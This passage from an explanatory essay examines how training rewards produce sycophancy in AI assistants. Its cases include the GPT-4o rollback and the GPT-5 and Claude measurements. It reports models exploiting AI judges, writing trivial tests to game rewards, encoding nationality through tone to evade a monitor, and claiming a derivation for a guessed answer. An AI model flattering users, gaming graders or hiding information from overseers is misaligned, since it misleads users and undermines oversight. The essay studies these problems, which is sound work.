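| Llama-8B-Instruct-RM | 19.8% | 38.2% | 20.7% |

Strong general models did better than most models trained specifically to judge. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on the original pairs (83.0 and 83.1 per cent), but one changed correct verdicts twice as often as the other across all the features tested.

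The rates probably overstate the bias of the best judges, because some verdicts would change after any rewriting. Across all twelve features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones, but also 291 wrong ones to correct. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 1,087 and 118, which clearly indicates a bias. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and Zhou and colleagues didn't show people the rewritten pairs, so we can't tell from the table whether an AI judge would be better than human annotators. It may be worse on length, since *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI judges favoured longer answers more than people did.

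An AI judge's small biases matter more when its scores are used to train a model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning easily exploit AI judges of school mathematics when developers give the judges no examples. The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions, so a developer couldn't have caught them by looking for strange text.

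*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that deferred to a supposed expert's false warning even though it had the right evidence. Two copies of the judge checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The copy that had received the warning failed the agent with a score of 0.70, while the other copy gave 0.99.

### Automatic checks of correctness

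A program that checks whether the final number is 36 gives no reward for writing 38, however persuasive the policy's argument. Unit tests do the same for code. That part of the reward no longer depends on approval, which explains why the answer checker produced the best policy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Wen and colleagues' control, trained on true correctness, relied on the same principle.

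A policy trained against an automatic check can learn to pass the check without doing the task. If the only test of a percentage function asks for 15 per cent of 240, a program that always returns 36 will pass. A check of the final answer also accepts a correct result reached by bad reasoning, and it gives a reply that praises the user's arithmetic the same score as one that only gives the answer. If the developer adds a second reward for how much users like the reply, the one with praise will score higher.

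Kenton and colleagues also found that the gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was much larger with the answer checker than with the AI judge. They don't know why. So even when a check is correct, what the policy learns from it may not all carry over to other problems.

Most open-ended work has no such check. Kenton and colleagues give the examples of summarising long documents, open-ended research, and decisions that involve competing values. A program can check whether a letter of apology names the right person and fits on one page, but not whether the writer ought to apologise. Some parts of advice can be checked, such as a price or a legal deadline, and it would be useful to stop rewarding errors in them. But the sycophantic part is often the judgement about who is in the right, and the reward for that judgement would still depend on somebody's approval.

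### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Reinforcement learning over several steps can also reward a model for early actions that make a later evaluation easier to pass. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If the evaluator checks only that each test is correct, thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9. The program then scores 0.6 against thorough tests and 1.0 against trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so the model earns more by writing trivial tests (1.9) than thorough ones (1.5).

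Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed cutting that link. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step only on its own reward, which can include an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The later program score no longer affects the choice of tests. In the example, both kinds of test earn 0.9, so training doesn't favor trivial ones. An overseer who noticed the difference could also give thorough tests a higher $r^A$.

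The experiment used this design with Gemini 1.5 Flash and gave both methods the same feedback. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests and earned high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

In another task, a model had to summarise loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decide each one from the summary alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the right decision in the data, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality.

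MONA can't solve ordinary sycophancy, as Farquhar and colleagues say. If a chatbot praises a user's business plan so that the user will rate a later reply generously, MONA stops the later rating from rewarding the praise. But if the user likes the praise itself, the immediate reward still favours it. The policy also still has an incentive to make its actions look promising to the overseer, so it might learn to propose plans that sound sensible whether or not they work.

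This conflicts with delayed feedback, which corrects hasty approval by showing evaluators what happened. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and based approval of the summary on that outcome. The summaries began to encode nationality again. Seeing the outcome helps when the deception fits into one reply, but it can reward a policy for arranging the outcome over several replies. A developer worried about both kinds of deception would need another way to improve the judgement of each step.

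The method may also miss good strategies whose value an overseer doesn't recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose failures they thought could be detected in other ways. They intended it for later systems whose plans people might not understand.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

OpenAI's "confessions" method does not change the reward for the model's answer, but has the model write a report on its own conduct after answering. The report covers how well the model followed its instructions, whether it cut corners, and what it was unsure about, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*. Training rewards the report only for honesty. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure a quarter of the time while training GPT-5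 on ordinary tasks.

Rewarding the report separately from the answer removes one reason to hide a fault. Suppose annotators' preferences give the answer 38 a reward of 1 and the answer 36 a reward of 0.6, and an honest report earns 1 either way. The policy does best by writing 38 and then reporting that it repeated a figure it had calculated to be wrong. If the developer deducted points from every answer that came with an admission, the policy could do better by writing 38 and admitting nothing.

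Training therefore still rewards answers that please the user. The reports give the developer a way to find these cases, which could guide new training data or a warning to the user. Using the reports to lower the reward for those answers would bring back the incentive to conceal.

Confessions also create a new evaluator to please, the one who grades the reports. A grader can easily check a report about 15 per cent of 240. But if a model takes a user's side in a family quarrel and then reports that its advice was balanced, a grader with the same preference for agreement would probably believe it. The report could even be sincere, if training had taught the model that supportive advice is good advice.

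## What deployed assistants show

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI says it flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), users shared screenshots of it praising whatever they had written, and one person said on Reddit that it had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine.

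This case involved real users and a commercial training process, unlike the simulated shops and therapy chats. But nearly everything known about the training comes from two accounts OpenAI wrote itself.

### From training to rollback

OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training separately, then combines them into one candidate model. This time the adjustments included newer data, changes to how the model used memory of a user's earlier chats, and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

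The candidate did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use with those for the old one. Some expert testers, who chat with each candidate before launch, thought this one felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it.

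OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few testers' doubts against good scores and satisfied users. It launched the model because the users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

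### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knows what it added to the training, which tests it ran and why it launched, but it is less certain what caused the rise in sycophancy. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed once they were combined. It believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its account, OpenAI doesn't identify the primary signal or say how heavily it weighted the thumbs reward or how much sycophancy rose.

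OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, explains more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models, whereas the later account says this update introduced a reward based on them. Both accounts may be true, but it is unclear whether the ratings were new to training or only had a more direct role than before.

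The rollback can't identify the cause because it reversed every change at once. To find the cause, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time. Neither account mentions such a test.

### A badly weighted reward

On one reading, the incident was a mistake in combining rewards. Changes that looked harmless separately could have caused it together. Suppose the combined reward initially scores a correction 0.4 points above an agreeing answer. With the 30 per cent starting rate of agreement and pressure of 5 from the earlier worked example, the policy ends up agreeing about 5 per cent of the time. If one change moves the gap 0.2 points towards agreement, that rate rises to 14 per cent. Three such changes together raise it to 54 per cent.

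The fault here would lie in how the reward signals are weighted, even if the reward model trained on thumbs data predicted users' clicks perfectly. OpenAI could then reduce the weight on clicks or add a reward that penalizes sycophancy. It has reason to keep using clicks, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

But a developer needs a way to notice that the weights are wrong. OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy, and the users in its A/B test liked the result.

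### Approval in the launch decision

On the other reading, the deeper fault was that users' approval helped both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against testing a model with the same workforce that trained it. In this case, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks contributed to the reward, and the A/B test counted the same kind of click, so a model that had learned to win approval without deserving it would tend to pass.

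Removing the thumbs reward would not have removed this problem. A company that launches whichever of several candidate models users like best is applying best-of-N selection to whole models instead of single answers. The expert testers were the only evaluators known to have had doubts, and the company launched the model anyway.

Several of OpenAI's promised changes concern oversight of this kind. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and treat deception, unreliability and problems with personality as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early phase in which volunteers would try new models, and wanted to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in training. The last two still rely on users' approval, which can stay mistaken over time.

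The approval reading has weaknesses too. The offline evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding and general usefulness as well as chat, also looked good. Users' feedback after launch helped OpenAI see that something was wrong, so their approval didn't always mislead it. Perhaps the larger audience included more people who dislike flattery. It may also matter that people saw one another's screenshots and so judged praise meant for somebody else. These explanations are guesses, because OpenAI doesn't break down the feedback.

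A single incident with several simultaneous changes isn't enough to show which reading is right, and both could be. Meta's experiment with Love reactions is better evidence about the reward, because it varied the weight on user feedback while keeping the other rewards the same. The GPT-4o case is more useful for understanding the launch decision, since OpenAI says that users' approval outweighed its testers' doubts.

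### A reward for avoiding sycophancy

OpenAI tried a more direct remedy for GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored the model's responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real traffic and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI had found that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than training does.

On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. OpenAI also checked a random sample of the fast version's responses in live traffic and found sycophancy 69 per cent less common than with the latest GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. The GPT-4o used for comparison was apparently from after the rollback, so the improvement goes beyond undoing the April update.

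The sycophancy score changed the oversight as well as the reward, because it added a judgement that users' clicks did not contain. OpenAI doesn't say who or what assigned the scores, or whether the same grader supplied both the reward and the test results. If the same grader supplied both, the model may have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that this grader recognises. Live traffic makes the prompts realistic but doesn't correct for what the grader misses. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

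OpenAI continued to shape ChatGPT around user reactions. GPT-5 in ChatGPT includes a router that chooses whether the fast or the slower model answers. OpenAI trains the router partly on when users switch models and how often they prefer each response, as well as on measured correctness. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer after feedback that it was too formal, adding touches such as "Good question". It said in the announcement that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. A user quoted the announcement in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* on OpenAI's developer forum and complained that "Great question!" now appeared in responses where it had not before.

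These cases document that user preferences affected a deployed assistant, but not that they made GPT-5 more sycophantic. Public leaderboards that rank models by visitors' votes could create a similar incentive, but OpenAI doesn't mention them in either account of the GPT-4o launch.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 again, this time with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. That figure covers how well ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards support, rather than sycophancy. Still, the update changed whom OpenAI consults about good answers, on a subject where a distressed user's approval is a poor guide.

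### Using complaints as test cases

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their personal life. An automatic classifier looked for signs of sycophancy, such as disproportionate praise or giving way when challenged. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were much more common than those about spirituality, and by these figures they accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic guidance.

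Users challenged Claude in 21 per cent of the relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent in other areas. Across the guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of those where the user pushed back and 9 per cent of those where the user did not. Some users criticised Claude's first assessment, while others supplied a lot of one-sided detail.

The researchers used these patterns to invent relationship scenarios for training. The model wrote two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution. The researchers then tested each trained model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as though it had written the earlier replies itself. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it also improved on other kinds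 of guidance, which the scenarios had not covered.

One user asked whether their texts came across as clingy or anxious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its view when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The test conversations came from people who had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Researchers used the clicks to find examples, and the classifier judged the new answers by a different standard. This is a safer use of user feedback than rewarding the model for each thumbs-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test of accuracy, built from conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Such tests miss the errors and flattery that nobody reports.

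Anthropic doesn't claim that the new scenarios caused the improvement, because much else changes between models and it had no otherwise identical model trained without them. The halving was measured on a deliberately difficult test, so it doesn't mean that sycophancy in everyday relationship advice fell from 25 to 12.5 per cent. The test uses conversations in which older models failed, which may favour a newer model with different weaknesses. Claude models graded both the training responses and the test, so they could miss the same faults in both, although the researchers checked a small number of the test grades by hand.

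### When flattery falls and something else gets worse

A model that never agrees would score well on a crude test of sycophancy but be unpleasant to use. Anthropic therefore also measures what it calls "wet blanket" behaviour, an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Anthropic reports that sycophancy "markedly improved" between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, except for wet-blanket responses.

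Results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, are also mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes about 3,200 sessions in which one AI model tested it in simulated situations and another scored the results. Opus 5 did as well as or better than three recent Claude models on sycophancy and most other measures of misleading users, but it was slightly more condescending. When users pressed it to accept something it knew to be false, it gave in more often than two of its predecessors and less often than the other recent ones.

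A low sycophancy score also doesn't rule out other ways of pleasing an evaluator. When Anthropic reviewed Opus 5's training, it found that the model had guessed the answer to a puzzle about a folded cube and called it a guess in its private reasoning. In its visible answer, the model claimed to have worked out how the diagonals on the faces would meet. That claim could impress a grader who sees only the answer, even though it isn't flattery.

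On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. It also did worse on OpenAI's health tests.

| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
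| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

Average answer length on the health questions fell by about 12 per cent. OpenAI adjusts the main HealthBench score for length, so shorter answers alone should not explain the lower score. The pattern resembles the side effects that Lamparth and colleagues found when they penalised length, but nobody has shown that reducing flattery caused these errors. OpenAI published no comparison of how much the two versions flatter, according to the specialist site Mixed, cited by Infobae, so outsiders cannot tell how much the intended behaviour improved.

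### Why the scores can't be ranked

Developers' sycophancy figures look comparable because many of them are percentages, but they measure different things.

| Model | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fast version | Fixed conversations resembling real traffic | 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o |
| GPT-5, fast version | Random sample of live responses | 69% lower (free users) and 75% lower (paying users) than GPT-4o |
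| Claude 4.5 models | Petri, Anthropic's automated audit | 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Relationship chats in which earlier models had been sycophantic | Half the rate of Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 3,200 simulated sessions | Similar to or lower than three recent Claude models |

The figure for the Claude 4.5 models comes second-hand, from *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a published check of developers' claims. It resembles GPT-5's result on live traffic, but the two reductions use different baseline models and tests. A company that starts with a very sycophantic model can report a large reduction and still have the more sycophantic assistant.

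The choice of conversations alone can greatly change a sycophancy score. In Anthropic's survey, the same classifier found sycophancy in 25 per cent of relationship conversations and 9 per cent of all guidance conversations. Guidance made up about 6 per cent of Claude's traffic, so if the rest contained no sycophancy, the rate across all conversations would be about 0.5 per cent. A company could then accurately publish any of the three figures as its sycophancy rate.

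Scores from one developer aren't always comparable over time either. OpenAI warns that it changes its policies, graders and datasets, so readers generally shouldn't compare a new safety score with one from an older system card. In Anthropic's audit of Opus 5, the judge scored nearly every session for every trait, including sessions where flattery was unlikely to come up, so the average score depends heavily on the mix of situations. Anthropic says the average is useful mainly for comparing models that have taken the same test.

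The models also change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, two months after Opus 5 (Anthropic, *System Card* for Opus 5.5, 2026). By late November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing OpenAI's next models in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* covers Anthropic's next models. A sycophancy score for Opus 5 may not describe any of these newer models.

Outside checks on sycophancy in deployed assistants are scarce. OpenAI itself measured the sycophancy results it published for GPT-5. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to Opus 5, but the institute tested whether the model would sabotage safety research, refuse to help with it or recognise that it was being tested, and did not measure sycophancy. The comparison of 11 models by Cheng and colleagues is more useful for ranking assistants because it judged them all by the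 same standard.

A more recent outside study appears to conflict with the developers' figures. Stanford University researchers examined how known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years, according to Gubailovsky's report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* on the Russian site TechInsider. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models almost never invented references. But three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with the user. Both results could be right, because the developers' figures show a fall between two models from one company, while the Stanford study followed a longer trend and may have used harder or different prompts. Finding out which explanation is right would require running both sets of tests on the same models.
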